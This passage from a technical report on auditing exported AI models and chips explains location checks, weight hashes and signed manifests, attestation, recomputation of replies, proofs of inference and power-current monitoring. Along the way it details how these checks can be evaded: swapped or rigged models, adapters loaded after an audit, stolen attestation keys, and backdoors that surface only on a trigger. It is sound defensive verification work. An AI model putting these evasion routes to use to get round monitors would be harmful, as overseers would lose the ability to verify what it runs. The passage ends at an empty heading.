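Scher and Thiergart describe a way to protect the key. The manufacturer would place the accelerator and a separate secure processor in a tamper-proof enclosure, and an attempt to extract the key could make the chip destroy itself. In 2025 they estimated that the device would take one to two years to develop and another year to mass-produce and fit to existing chips. Until such enclosures exist and outsiders have tried to break them, an auditor cannot rule out a decoy with remote checks alone.

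### What NVIDIA offers

In December 2025, NVIDIA announced monitoring software as an optional service that customers would install themselves. The software could read data from GPUs but not change their settings, and the company said its GPUs had no "hardware tracking technology, kill switches and backdoors".

The software, Fleet Intelligence, became generally available in May 2026. According to NVIDIA, it runs an attestation every day or on demand and sends the result to the company's verification service, which compares it with the reference values and returns a pass or a fail. Attestation works only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. If the example's accelerators are H200s, which are from the older Hopper generation, the service can list them and monitor their health but not attest them. Customers can download reports of the results, but a recipient could edit a downloaded file,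 so an auditor should get the reports directly from NVIDIA.

When NVIDIA made the tool compulsory for some overseas AI cloud companies on 30 November 2026, it said the tool covered more than 100,000 GPUs and staff would also check customers' sites after delivery, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. The announcement left out details an auditor would need. NVIDIA gave no enforcement procedures or penalties, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. It also gave no timetable and did not explain how it would verify locations, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026).

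How locations are verified matters most. Fleet Intelligence groups machines by the site under which the customer enrolled them. If an audit takes a machine's location from that enrolment, it is relying on the recipient's own declaration. A measured delay in communication would be independent evidence. Avellar and Grunewald report that NVIDIA is developing a check that times communication with its own servers, starting with Blackwell chips, and that a rudimentary prototype already exists for the H100.

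### The argument over tracking

In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association objected that chip tracking is untested and possibly infeasible. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the Chip Security Act, says that NVIDIA's representatives privately told him it is feasible. He described their reaction in technical discussions as "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises his interview with MIT Technology Review. Foster said that the representatives put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to requests to confirm his account.

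The dispute could affect what the law requires, because the bill, as Avellar and Grunewald quote it, calls for techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" when it is enacted. Delay checks can fairly be called untested against a determined smuggler, but the H100 prototype and NVIDIA's own development work make it harder to call them infeasible.

Cost is also a weak objection to location verification. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), estimated that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Avellar and Grunewald put the cost of deployment at scale higher, at up to $1 million for firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for landmark servers. In September 2026 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology found that location signals would be the cheapest of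 the bill's options, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026).

NVIDIA has also argued that the problem is too small to justify tracking. In October it called the known diversion of controlled products insignificant compared with the computing capacity China already has. That claim is hard to reconcile with the scale of the shipments alleged in the Super Micro case.

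Some of the resistance may come from concern about stricter laws later. The Chip Security Act would require location checks without disabling chips, but Infobae reports that Foster plans a stricter bill for next year that would require advanced processors to verify a licence before connecting. That would be much closer to the kill switch that NVIDIA says its chips lack, and a fault in the licensing system could stop honest customers' work. A location check doesn't carry this risk if the chip keeps running when the check fails.

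### Chips that do not answer

An accelerator still in its box cannot sign an attestation. Avellar and Grunewald point out that delay checks also work only once the chips are installed and connected, so they miss diversion during shipping and storage. In the Super Micro case, a remote check could not have distinguished the alleged replicas from genuine servers in boxes, because neither would have replied.

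The auditor can deal with this by setting deadlines. Each accelerator might have to respond for the first time within 60 days of delivery. After that, if one did not respond for two weeks, the recipient would have to record it in the registry as spare or under repair and make it available for inspection. With about nine failures a year in the example, a few unresponsive accelerators would be normal, but forty that stopped responding in the same week would justify a visit.

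If checks are weekly, a recipient could still pass one on Monday and ship the accelerator on Tuesday. The auditor would notice the following Monday, far sooner than with quarterly inspections but probably too late to stop the shipment.

Some legitimate sites, such as a government's classified data centre, have no outside connection. The auditor could install its own sealed computer on the internal network of such a site to act as the landmark. The timing could be very precise at such short range, since a tenth of a millisecond corresponds to 15 km. But the recipient could move the landmark along with the accelerators, so the auditor would need to fix it to the building and check its seal on visits.

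The auditor's computer would also need its own copies of the reference values and the list of revoked certificates, which NVIDIA's verification software normally checks online. If the auditor updated these copies every three months, the computer could accept a certificate for up to three months after NVIDIA had revoked it. The results could leave the site as a list of which accelerators passed and which failed, short enough for the recipient's security staff to read before releasing it.

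## Recording the weights: hashes, manifests and signatures

An accelerator could pass these remote checks while running any model, because its report covers firmware and drivers but not weights. So the provider has to record the weights separately before the handover, while it still has a copy that nobody else has handled.

The example's baseline already has a SHA-256 hash for each of the 128 weight files of 8 GiB. With a little more work, the provider can also record enough to locate a change and show whether anyone approved it.

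### What a matching hash rules out

SHA-256 has 2²⁵⁶ possible values and the number of possible files is unlimited, so some different files must share a hash, but nobody can find them in practice. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) lists two properties behind this: it is hard to find any two inputs with the same hash (collision resistance), and hard to find an input that produces a given hash (preimage resistance).

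A recipient that wants to alter the weights unnoticed has to match a hash the provider has already recorded, which would take about 2²⁵⁶ attempts by trial and error. A dishonest provider has an easier task because it can prepare two files in advance, perhaps a clean model for testing and a flawed one for delivery, and can use any pair with the same hash. Finding one takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts, so a machine that computed a billion billion hashes per second would still need about ten trillion years.

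### A tree of a million pieces

If one of the 128 hashes does not match, the auditor knows only that something in the 8 GiB it covers is different. A hash tree, the structure that Cankaya proposed for TSMC's chip records, can locate the change.

The provider splits the weights into 1 MiB pieces, which gives 2⁴⁰ / 2²⁰ = 2²⁰ pieces, or 1,048,576. It hashes each piece and repeatedly combines the hashes in pairs until, after 20 rounds, one 32-byte value called the root is left. The first 13 rounds combine hashes within each file, and the last 7 combine the results from the 128 files.

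Suppose the auditor holds the root and wants to check piece 700,000. It needs the piece and 20 more hashes, one for the neighbouring branch at each level. It computes *x₀ = H(piece)*, and then at each level

*xₖ₊₁ = H(xₖ ‖ sₖ)* or *H(sₖ ‖ xₖ)*,

where *sₖ* is the neighbour's hash and the order depends on which side the neighbour is on. If *x₂₀* equals the root, the piece is unaltered. The 20 hashes take up only 640 bytes. The entire tree takes up just under 64 MiB, so the provider can easily store all of it. An auditor with two complete trees can start at the root and follow the mismatched branches down to each altered piece.

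The tree also lets the auditor check a random sample of pieces, using the same arithmetic as for sampling accelerators. To have a 95% chance of detecting a change to 1% of the pieces, the auditor needs to check 299 of them, less than 0.03% of the weights. Retraining the whole model is even easier to detect. Each piece holds about half a million 16-bit numbers, and changing any one of them changes the hash, so almost every piece will fail the check.

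Sampling is unlikely to catch small edits. A matrix of 7,000 by 2,000 one-byte numbers takes up about 14 pieces, and a sample of 299 has only a 0.4% chance of including any of them. If only one piece has changed, the auditor must check 996,148 pieces for a 95% chance of finding it, and rehashing everything would take little more work. Either way, the auditor must also establish that the pieces come from the copy the recipient actually uses.

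### How long hashing takes

SHA-256 processes a file in order, and each step depends on the one before. But different processors can hash separate files or pieces at the same time, which is much faster for big models. Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software, timed an early version of its model-signing program on Falcon-7B, a 14 GB model. The last column below applies each measured speed to the example's weights.

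| Measurement | Data checked | Time | 1 TiB at the same speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigstore, 2 virtual processors | 14 GB | 123 seconds | 2.7 hours |
| Dhekne | 1 GiB | 3.3 seconds | 57 minutes |
| Sigstore, 48 virtual processors | 14 GB | 11.8 seconds | 15 minutes |
| Sigstore, 48 virtual processors, 1 GB parts hashed in parallel | 14 GB | 1.8 seconds | 2.4 minutes |

The fastest figure is probably optimistic for 1 TiB. Sigstore ran each test once, on a machine with enough memory to hold the whole 14 GB model. To match that figure, the example's weights would have to be read from disks at nearly 8 GB per second. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) gives slower estimates for ordinary processors, with several minutes for 100 GB and possibly tens of minutes for models approaching 1 TB.

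GPUs can speed up hashing. Gan and Ghodsi built SHA-256 hash trees on an A100 up to 52 times faster than on a CPU, though their largest model had only 1.6 billion parameters. The root of a tree differs from the plain SHA-256 hash of the same file, so the baseline should include both. The provider can compute them together while reading the weights once.

### The signed manifest

If the provider signed each file separately, a recipient could mix genuine files from two versions and every signature would still be valid. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) gives this as one reason to sign the whole list at once. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, has a standard format for this called Model Signing (OMS). *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presents the format.

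OMS stores the record in a separate signature file and leaves the model's files unchanged. The signature file has three layers. The innermost layer is the manifest, which lists each file's path and hash. The middle layer is an envelope that adds the signature. The outer layer contains what a verifier needs to check the signature, such as a public key, a certificate chain or a log entry.

The verifying program checks the signature, rehashes the model's files and compares the results with the manifest. Red Hat demonstrates this on a small IBM model by deleting its configuration file. Verification then fails, even though the weights have not changed.

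An auditor should also look for files that are stored with the model but not listed in the manifest. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) suggests that websites hosting models could reject uploads that contain them. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) by default skips files that belong to Git, a system for tracking versions of code, so the auditor has to check those separately.

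### Who signs, and what a public log adds

The provider signs the manifest. OMS lets the provider use a plain key, a certificate from its own organisation or Sigstore's "keyless" method. In the keyless method, an employee or an automated process logs in through Google, GitHub or Microsoft and receives a certificate for that identity. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the certificate lasts just long enough to sign one model. This leaves no permanent key to steal, but somebody who takes over the login could sign models as the provider.

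Sigstore records each keyless signature in a public append-only log. The verifier checks a short proof that the signature is in the log. The log also records when each signature was added, which makes it much harder for the provider to invent a baseline after a dispute begins. The provider can also watch the log for signatures it didn't authorise, such as a rogue employee's.

A provider could sign two manifests, log both, and give one to the recipient and the other to the auditor. The log would expose this only to someone who looked up all of the provider's entries. Google, which helped develop the signing program, therefore overstates the log's value for an audit when it claims that the log rules out "split-view attacks", in which different users get different models that they believe are the same.

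A public entry also reveals that the provider signed something, and when, which may be unacceptable for a delivery to a defence ministry. Sigstore's program can use a private log instead. The auditor would then need to save its own copy of the log's latest hash regularly, as with the hardware registry.

NVIDIA, the clearest example of regular use, has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue with OMS since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. Google, Intel, Meta, IBM and Microsoft contributed to the project but do not necessarily sign all their own models. The software was still maturing in October 2025, when version 1.1.1 carried the label "alpha" even though Google had announced version 1.0 as the first stable release.

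NVIDIA signs its models just before publication. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends signing as early as possible, ideally when training ends, because an insider could alter the model between training and publication. A second signature at publication is still useful, and comparing the two manifests would reveal any change in between.

These systems mainly protect a customer who wants an honest answer, so in an export audit the auditor has to run the check or find another reason to trust the result.

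### Everything around the weights

A recipient can change a model's behaviour considerably without touching the weight files:

| Component | What it does | Example of a change |
|---|---|---|
| Tokenizer | Turns text into the numbered units that the model processes | Swapping two entries, so the model reads one word as another |
| Configuration | Sets the number of layers, the input length and other dimensions | Altering a scaling factor used in every calculation |
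| Code | Runs the model and any filters around it | Removing a filter that blocks forbidden requests |
| Prompt template | Adds fixed instructions to each request | Deleting the provider's restrictions |
| Adapter | Adds trained corrections to the weights while the model runs | Loading corrections that undo the model's safety training |

In each case all 128 weight hashes would still match, so the manifest should cover all these components and either list the permitted adapters or state that there are none.

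Adapters need particular attention because they are small and effective. The common type, LoRA, replaces a weight matrix *W* with *W + BA*, where *B* and *A* are two much thinner matrices. If *W* is 8,192 by 8,192 and the thin matrices are 16 numbers wide, the adapter has 262,144 numbers compared with 67 million in *W*, a ratio of 1 to 256. At that ratio, an adapter for the example's entire model would take up 4 GiB. The recipient could load it after the auditor leaves and remove it before the next visit.

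Spoczynski and Melara point out that the record must also tie an adapter to its base model. An adapter approved for one model could affect another quite differently, so its signed entry should include the root of the base model's weights.

The versions of the surrounding software are harder to judge. Dhekne's library records the versions of a limited set of packages and compares only those relevant to the model. In 14 controlled tests, it flagged the relevant changes and ignored the unrelated ones. But a new version of a package may not affect the model, and some changes in behaviour have causes that don't show up in package versions. An auditor should treat a version mismatch as a reason to ask questions.

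### When an honest recipient breaks the match

Recipients often have good reasons to change the files. They might convert them from pickle, a common Python format that can run hidden code when someone opens the file, or divide the weights differently (sharding) to fit eight accelerators. Neither change has to alter any weights, but the files will no longer match the manifest.

The provider can prepare for this by also hashing each tensor, a named block of numbers within the model, along with its name, dimensions and number format. An auditor can then reassemble the tensors from the new files and compare their hashes with the originals. Sigstore's program is designed to allow tensor hashes, but version 1.1.1 supports hashing only files and parts of files.

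Quantization changes the weights by rounding them to a lower precision, for example from 16 bits each to 4, which shrinks the example's 1 TiB to roughly 256 GiB. Many different originals round to the same result, so nobody can recover the originals from the rounded weights. But if the recipient names the program, version and settings it used, the auditor can quantize the provider's copy the same way and compare hashes, provided the program gives identical results every time.

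Fine-tuning, which means further training on new data, is harder to repeat. The auditor would need the recipient's data, and even small differences in the order in which a GPU adds numbers can change the final weights. If the recipient trained only some layers, the auditor can still use separate hashes for each layer, which Gan and Ghodsi's system can produce, to confirm that the other layers are unchanged.

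### A chain of approved versions

A mismatch with the original baseline could be an approved change or tampering. To tell them apart, the provider and recipient need a record of every new version, signed by both. Each record should contain the root hashes of the old and new versions, a description of the change, and the date.

Suppose the recipient quantizes the model in March and fine-tunes the original in June. Both new versions have the original as their parent. If the recipient later merges two versions, the result has two parents. In October the auditor computes the root of the weights on the machine and looks it up in the records. If it matches the June version, the auditor can trace that version back to the delivery. If it isn't there, the recipient has run an unapproved version.

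Once the provider has the new root, it must sign before the recipient starts using that version. Otherwise a recipient caught with altered weights could call them a fine-tuned version and ask for approval afterwards. The records also need to show when the provider withdraws a version, or the recipient could go back to one with a known flaw that still has a genuine signature.

Several groups have proposed chains like this. The Coalition for Secure AI makes linked signatures the second of its three maturity levels for model signing. A draft internet specification by Sharif would extend the chain from the training data to individual outputs, with each signed record referring to the previous one.

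These records show who made a claim, but not whether it is true. A recipient could train a version to ignore the provider's restrictions and describe it as "fine-tuned on customer-service records". The provider should therefore test each version before signing its record. Some recipients will resist, because a version trained on secret data may reveal some of that data.

### Committing to weights without revealing them

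Recipients with secret data and providers with secret weights can both use a commitment, a value that fixes what somebody has without disclosing it. According to *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026), a commitment must be hiding, meaning it reveals nothing about the contents, and binding, meaning its maker can't later open it to different contents.

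A plain hash is binding but not fully hiding. Nobody can work backwards from the root to 1 TiB of weights, but anyone can hash a model they already have and see whether it matches. A journalist could use a published root to discover that a ministry's secret system is an unmodified copy of Kimi K3. As with secret registry entries, a random number prevents this. The provider chooses a 32-byte value *ρ* and publishes

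*c = H(ρ ‖ root).*

When an audit is due, the provider gives *ρ* and the root to the auditor, who recomputes *c* and compares.

If the auditor will also see individual pieces, each piece needs its own random value. The proof for piece 700,000 includes the hash of the piece next to it. Without the random values, the auditor could use that hash to test guesses about a piece it was never meant to see.

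A provider can also prove facts about committed weights without opening the commitment. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reports a test on a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, in which the verifier checked part of a calculation in 46.3 seconds without having the weights. The proof covered only 5 of the calculation's 163 parts, and the model could take in no more than eight tokens (words or parts of words). The paper's figures imply that the calculation itself took about 13 hours, which is too slow for routine audits, although most of the time was spent on single-threaded arithmetic that better software could presumably speed up. Checking without the weights doesn't guarantee that they stay secret, so the provider still has to choose a hiding commitment.

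### Where to keep the records and keys

The provider should keep the signing key in a hardware device that can sign without releasing the key. Sigstore's program supports such devices. The auditor should get the matching public key directly from the provider, not from the recipient.

The auditor and the recipient should each keep the signed manifest, the version records, the public key and preferably the 64 MiB hash tree. Together, these are small enough to store almost anywhere. If the provider marks each recipient's copy differently to trace leaks, each copy needs its own manifest and tree.

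Hashes cannot restore lost weights, so the provider should also keep a complete copy of every version it has delivered. Without that copy, an auditor could locate an altered piece but not determine what had changed. The research institute RAND includes secure backups and a central inventory of models in its list of security controls. The provider must also protect the random values behind its commitments. If the provider loses them, it can never open the commitments, and if they leak, outsiders can again test their guesses.

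### Flaws older than the baseline

A matching hash shows only that the weights have not changed since the baseline was recorded, so it cannot reveal a flaw that was already there. Gan and Ghodsi cite an intern who sabotaged AI models inside ByteDance, the Chinese technology company. Google limits its promise about signed models to those trained on trustworthy systems.

Testing the model before signing helps, but Luck and colleagues show how a dishonest provider can cheat. They built a model that scored over 99% on the auditor's test data and below 30% on new data of the same kind. The method works when the provider knows the test data in advance and can design the training data around it. A commitment would not prevent this, because the provider could commit to the rigged model and then deliver it. The provider should therefore commit to the weights first, and the auditor should then test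 them on data the provider has never seen.

Even a careful test can miss a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular input. If someone discovers a backdoor two years later, the provider can use the manifests and version records to identify every recipient of the affected weights and every approved version derived from them.

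## Checking which weights are stored and which are running

A signed manifest records what the provider delivered, but the auditor still has to find out whether the recipient has those weights and uses them. The weakest check is to ask the recipient for the hash of each file. Anyone with the manifest can copy out its 128 hashes, and the recipient received it at the handover, so the recipient could pass this check even if it deleted the weights a year ago.

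### Adding a challenge

To prevent this, the auditor can send a challenge *r* and ask for *H(r ‖ W)*, where *W* is the weight file. The manifest does not contain that value, and the recipient cannot compute it before learning *r*. The challenge has to come first because SHA-256 reads its input in order and carries forward only a short internal state. If the auditor asked for *H(W ‖ r)*, the recipient could process *W* once, save the state, delete the weights and still answer every later challenge.

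The auditor must also know the right answer. A provider doing its own audit can compute it from its own copy of *W*. A government inspector probably has no copy, so the provider can choose challenges when it records the baseline, compute the answers and give the inspector the list. Weekly checks over five years need 260 pairs of challenges and answers, which take about 16 kilobytes. At the speed Dhekne measured, one processor would need about ten days to prepare the list. The inspector can use each pair only once and must keep the list secret from the recipient.

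A correct answer shows that somebody with access to the whole file computed the hash after the auditor sent the challenge. As with a chip's attestation, it does not show where this happened, since the recipient could have forwarded the challenge. It also does not show that the file is in use. The recipient could keep the approved weights on an unused disk and serve its users from an altered version.

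### Hashing the weights where they run

Attestation can link the recorded hash to the running model. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) describes the standard form, which covers the program but not the weights, since the program loads those later as data. The program therefore has to hash the weights itself and add the result to what the hardware signs.

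*PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, built on an Intel server with one H100. The model runs in a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the processor isolates from all other software on the server. The auditor sends a query and a challenge. The virtual machine copies the model from disk into its protected memory, hashes it there, runs the query on the GPU and hashes the reply. The processor then signs the challenge together with the hashes of the model, the tokenizer, the query and the reply, and the GPU's own attestation goes with them. Because the virtual machine hashes the model after loading it, the recipient cannot swap the file on disk between the two steps.

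The auditor compares the model's hash with the one in the manifest, and the hash of the virtual machine's software with a reference value. If both match and the hardware is sound, the auditor can rule out even a single changed bit in the weights.

Hashing takes most of the extra time. Answering one question with Llama 3.1 8B, a 15 GB model, took 43.3 seconds instead of 14.5, and hashing accounted for 27 of those seconds. A session of 50 questions took only 29 seconds longer (256 instead of 227), because the system hashed the model once. At the same speed, the example's 1 TiB of weights would take about half an hour to hash each time a server loaded them. Chantasantitam and colleagues also assume that the weights fit in the GPU's memory. They tested one GPU, and the example's weights would need about twelve of that kind.

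The trust assumptions are a bigger problem for an export audit. Chantasantitam and colleagues checked the protocol's logic with Tamarin, a tool for analysing security protocols, assuming that the hardware's keys stay secret. They exclude side channels (leaks through timing, for example) and physical attacks, such as tapping the memory connections or swapping GPUs. But the recipient has the server in its own building for years, and researchers with physical access have extracted attestation keys from some Intel CPUs. With such a key, the recipient could sign a report listing the approved weights while running different ones.

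### Recomputing sampled replies

An auditor that distrusts the recipient's hardware can run the check on its own. It takes a query and its reply from the recipient's logs, runs the query through a trusted copy of the model and compares the output with the logged reply. The auditor needs the model's weights and settings as well as the logged queries and replies, and a defence ministry may refuse to hand over the logs.

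Even an honest recipient's replies will not match exactly, because how busy a GPU is affects the order in which it adds numbers, and that order affects the rounding. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which one prompt, run 1,000 times through a large Qwen model with no deliberate randomness, produced 80 different outputs.

Most services also add randomness on purpose. At each step the model gives every possible next token *i* a score *ℓᵢ*. The software then draws random noise *gᵢ* from a seed, computes

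*zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T × gᵢ,*

and picks the token with the largest *z*. The temperature *T* sets how much the noise matters. If the auditor knows the seed, it can reproduce the noise exactly, leaving only the rounding differences in *ℓ*.

Token-DiFR, the method that Karvonen and colleagues propose, uses this to score each token. If the recipient's log contains token *t* and the auditor's copy would have picked token *u*, the score is

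*δ = z_u − z_t.*

The score is zero when the two agree, small when rounding changed the result of a close choice, and large when the auditor's copy would have been very unlikely to produce *t*. The auditor averages the scores over many tokens and compares the average with a threshold set from runs known to be honest.

More than 98% of tokens matched exactly between honest runs. With 300 tokens, the method distinguished a model quantized to 4 bits from the original with an AUC above 0.999. AUC is the chance that a method ranks a random altered sample as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Mixed hardware makes the method less sensitive. On a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, harmless differences between A100s and H200s partly hid a change in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1, though the larger changes were still detectable.

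The recipient's only extra work is to use and record agreed seeds. The auditor can process a finished reply all at once, which Karvonen and colleagues say is often three to five times faster than generating it. The auditor would still need its own large server for the model in the example.

### Fingerprints of the calculation

The recipient can also save a fingerprint of the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes to produce each token. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) takes the 128 largest values in the last layer once every 32 tokens and encodes them as a polynomial. It uses the largest values because rounding affects them least. Each fingerprint takes up 258 bytes, about a thousandth of the space the full activations would need. A site that generated a billion tokens a day would store about 8 GB of fingerprints a day.

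In tests on three models with 8 to 10 billion parameters, Ong and colleagues' method, TOPLOC, detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision and raised no false alarms. Karvonen and colleagues dispute part of this, reporting that TOPLOC's single threshold for all models misses small deviations such as quantization. Their own fingerprint, Activation-DiFR, detected 4-bit quantization with an AUC above 0.999 from two tokens.

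The fingerprint needs two tokens instead of 300, but it proves less than the seeded test. A recipient could write a reply with a forbidden model, feed the finished text through the approved one and save the activations, which would produce a valid fingerprint. The fingerprint shows that the approved model has processed the text, while the seeded test also checks that the approved model would have chosen those words. An auditor worried about substitution should use the seeded test, and should set the seeds itself or fix a rule for them so that the recipient cannot search for a convenient one.

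Neither method detects small edits as well as a hash does. If the recipient had added a backdoor that responds to one secret phrase, the altered model might still give ordinary replies with ordinary scores to every query in the sample.

### Testing the model from outside

Sometimes the auditor gets neither seeds nor activations and can only send queries. Researchers have studied this case because companies that buy access to a model over the internet have the same problem. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) examines hosts that secretly run a different model from the one they bill for.

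Karvonen and colleagues describe two tests that compare many replies from the suspect service with replies from a trusted copy. Model Equality Testing measures whether the two sets of text differ more than would be expected by chance. The Rank-based Uniformity Test takes one reply per prompt from the suspect service and typically 100 from the trusted copy, and ranks the suspect reply among them by probability. Over many prompts, the ranks should be spread evenly if both run the same model, and if they bunch together, the models or their settings differ. This test needs the trusted copy's internal probabilities but only text from the suspect service.

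The main burden is generating the reference replies. A test with 500 prompts would need 50,000 of them at the usual rate of 100 per prompt, though the auditor can generate them on its own machines without warning the recipient.

A failed test is hard to interpret. Karvonen and colleagues report that when Moonshot compared companies serving Kimi K2, some reached only 61% to 72% similarity with a reference in how the model called external tools. Those companies might have altered the model or run it badly. Anthropic has disclosed that a bug in its service went undetected for weeks and sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into replies to English prompts. A recipient that adds its own instructions to each query will also change the replies without changing the weights.

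A host can also pass a test while still substituting another model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* considers hosts that do this for only a random share of queries, or that recognise test questions and answer those with the promised model. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) includes partial substitution in its tests of relays, services that pass customers' queries on to other companies' models. It uses reference fingerprints of 16 models from 10 families and estimates what share of the replies came from a substitute. That estimate is useful only if the recipient treats the auditor's queries like everyone else's, so the auditor should send them through ordinary accounts and make them look like ordinary work.

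### Proofs of inference

With a cryptographic proof of inference, the recipient proves that a reply came from the committed weights, and the auditor doesn't need the weights or have to trust the recipient's hardware. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), this is slow because the proof system must express every step of the calculation in exact arithmetic on large whole numbers, while AI chips are built for quick, approximate arithmetic. The proof system must also account for every intermediate value.

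Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, offer a cheaper method. The recipient commits to all the activations from one reply. The auditor picks a random number in the output and checks that it follows from the previous layer:

*aⱼ = φ(Σᵢ wᵢⱼ aᵢ),*

where the *aᵢ* are the activations that feed into *aⱼ*, the *wᵢⱼ* are the committed weights and *φ* is a fixed function. It then picks one of those *aᵢ* at random and repeats the check, layer by layer, back to the input.

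| Method | Model | Time to produce the proof | Size of the proof | Time to verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM, full proof | 13 billion parameters, 2,048 tokens | 803 s | Under 200 kB | Not listed |
| zkLLM, timed by Anchuri and colleagues | Llama 2, 7 billion | 388 s | 183 kB | 2.4 s |
| Attestable, full proof, vendor's claim | Gemma 4, 31 billion | 0.019 s per token | 4.4 to 7.9 MiB | Not listed |
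| Random paths | Llama 2, 7 billion | 5.8 ms to commit | About 3.4 MB | 12 ms |

The first and third rows come from the review by Xia and colleagues, who caution that such figures are not directly comparable. The third row's figure comes from a company blog post that was not peer reviewed. If independent tests confirm it, full proofs could become practical for routine use. Otherwise, they suit an occasional spot check on a small model.

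If the underlying mathematics holds, a cheat has a negligible chance of passing a full proof. The random-path method gives no such guarantee. Its formal argument covers only substitutes that behave substantially differently from the approved model, so a lightly edited model might pass. Anchuri and colleagues also tried to forge activations for Llama 2 and checked the forgeries along about 3.5 million paths. The closest scored 0.373 on their scale, where a perfect forgery would score 0. This is encouraging, but it shows only that the attacks they tried failed. Each random-path check also reveals some of the weights to the auditor.

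*Agree on the Model, Verify the Inference* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to linking a registry with a running model. A trusted registrar receives the weights, commits to them and publishes an identifier for the model. Each later proof must agree with the registered commitment. The scheme works on specially restructured models, and the proof covers only their main matrix calculations. It assumes, without proof, that certain correction values were computed properly. To save the auditor work, it gives some checks to a second computer and assumes that whoever runs that computer does not collude with the recipient. Liang and colleagues state that their experiments do not verify a language model from end to end.

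### What a certificate leaves out

Some recipients will want to prove things about a model whose weights they refuse to share. For example, a ministry that fine-tunes the provider's model on secret records could offer, instead of the weights, a proof that the new version scores well on the provider's safety test. Luck and colleagues showed, by building rigged models, that a valid proof of this kind can be nearly worthless.

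They explain the trick with an insurer that saves money by denying claims. An auditor wants proof that the insurer's model is accurate and lets the insurer see the test cases in advance. The insurer builds training data in which each test case has the correct answer but is surrounded by near-copies labelled "deny", then trains the model on it. The model answers every test case correctly and denies almost everything else. The cryptography works as designed, since the insurer did train the model that way and the model does pass the test. But the certificate covers only those test cases, while its user assumes it covers future customers.

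Comparing the training data with the test data does not reliably expose the trick, because the insurer can add copies of the test cases until standard statistical tests show no difference. Luck and colleagues examined nine published certification schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable. Three of the six are vulnerable if the auditor uses public test data, as the schemes' designers suggest. The remedy is again for the insurer to commit first and the auditor to test on fresh data, so the auditor cannot reuse one test for several versions.

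A proof of inference leaves a similar gap. It shows that the committed weights produced a reply, but it will still be valid if the commitment is to the wrong version, so the auditor has to compare the commitment with the provider's signed version records.

### Signatures in the power supply

The checks described so far examine files or replies, so they would miss a recipient that uses the same accelerators for other work, such as unapproved fine-tuning, between queries. The current that a chip draws changes with its work, and an auditor can measure it without the recipient's software. Scher and Thiergart suggested recording signatures of permitted work during temporary access to the hardware, then watching for departures from them. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested the idea on one H200.

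He clamped a probe around the GPU's auxiliary power cable and recorded 23.4 hours of current. The permitted work consisted of reading prompts, generating text and sitting idle. He divided the recordings into five-second windows, described each by 25 features, and fitted a model to the permitted windows only. The model gives a high score to any window unlike those. He set the threshold at the score that 5% of windows in a second set of permitted recordings exceeded. An alarm starts when three of five successive windows exceed the threshold.

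The model was fitted without any examples of training, yet it flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained training, including training that alternated with permitted work or ran beside it on the same GPU. In continuous monitoring, it detected all 188 hidden episodes, with a median delay of 3 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, monitors on the example's 2,048 accelerators would raise about 230 false alarms an hour, although a rate based on one alarm is very uncertain. Most of the 8.8 hours was idle time, and less than half an hour was text generation.

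The method depends on honest reference recordings, and some faults in them give no warning:

| Reference recordings | Hidden training | Alarms during permitted work |
|---|---|---|
| All permitted work | All 188 episodes detected | One in 8.8 hours |
| Idle time missing | Alarm already on when most episodes began | Almost constant while idle |
| Idle time used to set the threshold but not to fit the model | All 188 episodes missed | None |
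| 18 windows of training added to the 340 that set the threshold | Hardest case missed completely | Fewer than before |

In the last two rows, the monitor raises no alarm, so the auditor has no reason to suspect it is faulty. Kimpson recommends occasionally running known training to check whether the alarm goes off. This test exposed the fault in the third row but not the one in the fourth, where the monitor still flagged training run openly and missed only training run alongside permitted work. The test training therefore has to be as well disguised as the best-hidden cheating.

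The handover is a good time to make the recordings, because the provider can still control what runs on the machines. But one visit may not be enough. In a rough check, a reference from a single session wrongly flagged 29% of text generation on other days.

All the recordings used one GPU and one model with 168 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than the example's. None of the hidden training adapted to the detector, and the recordings did not include the disguise that had worked best against earlier detectors. That disguise hides small amounts of adapter training among other work, and it had cut detection to as low as 43%. Kimpson also did not test swapped weights, which is the most important gap for an audit of weights. An altered model of the same size and design does the same multiplications in the same order, so its current may look much like the original's. The signature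 is therefore better suited to detecting unapproved training than to identifying the weights.

### Queries and machines outside the sample

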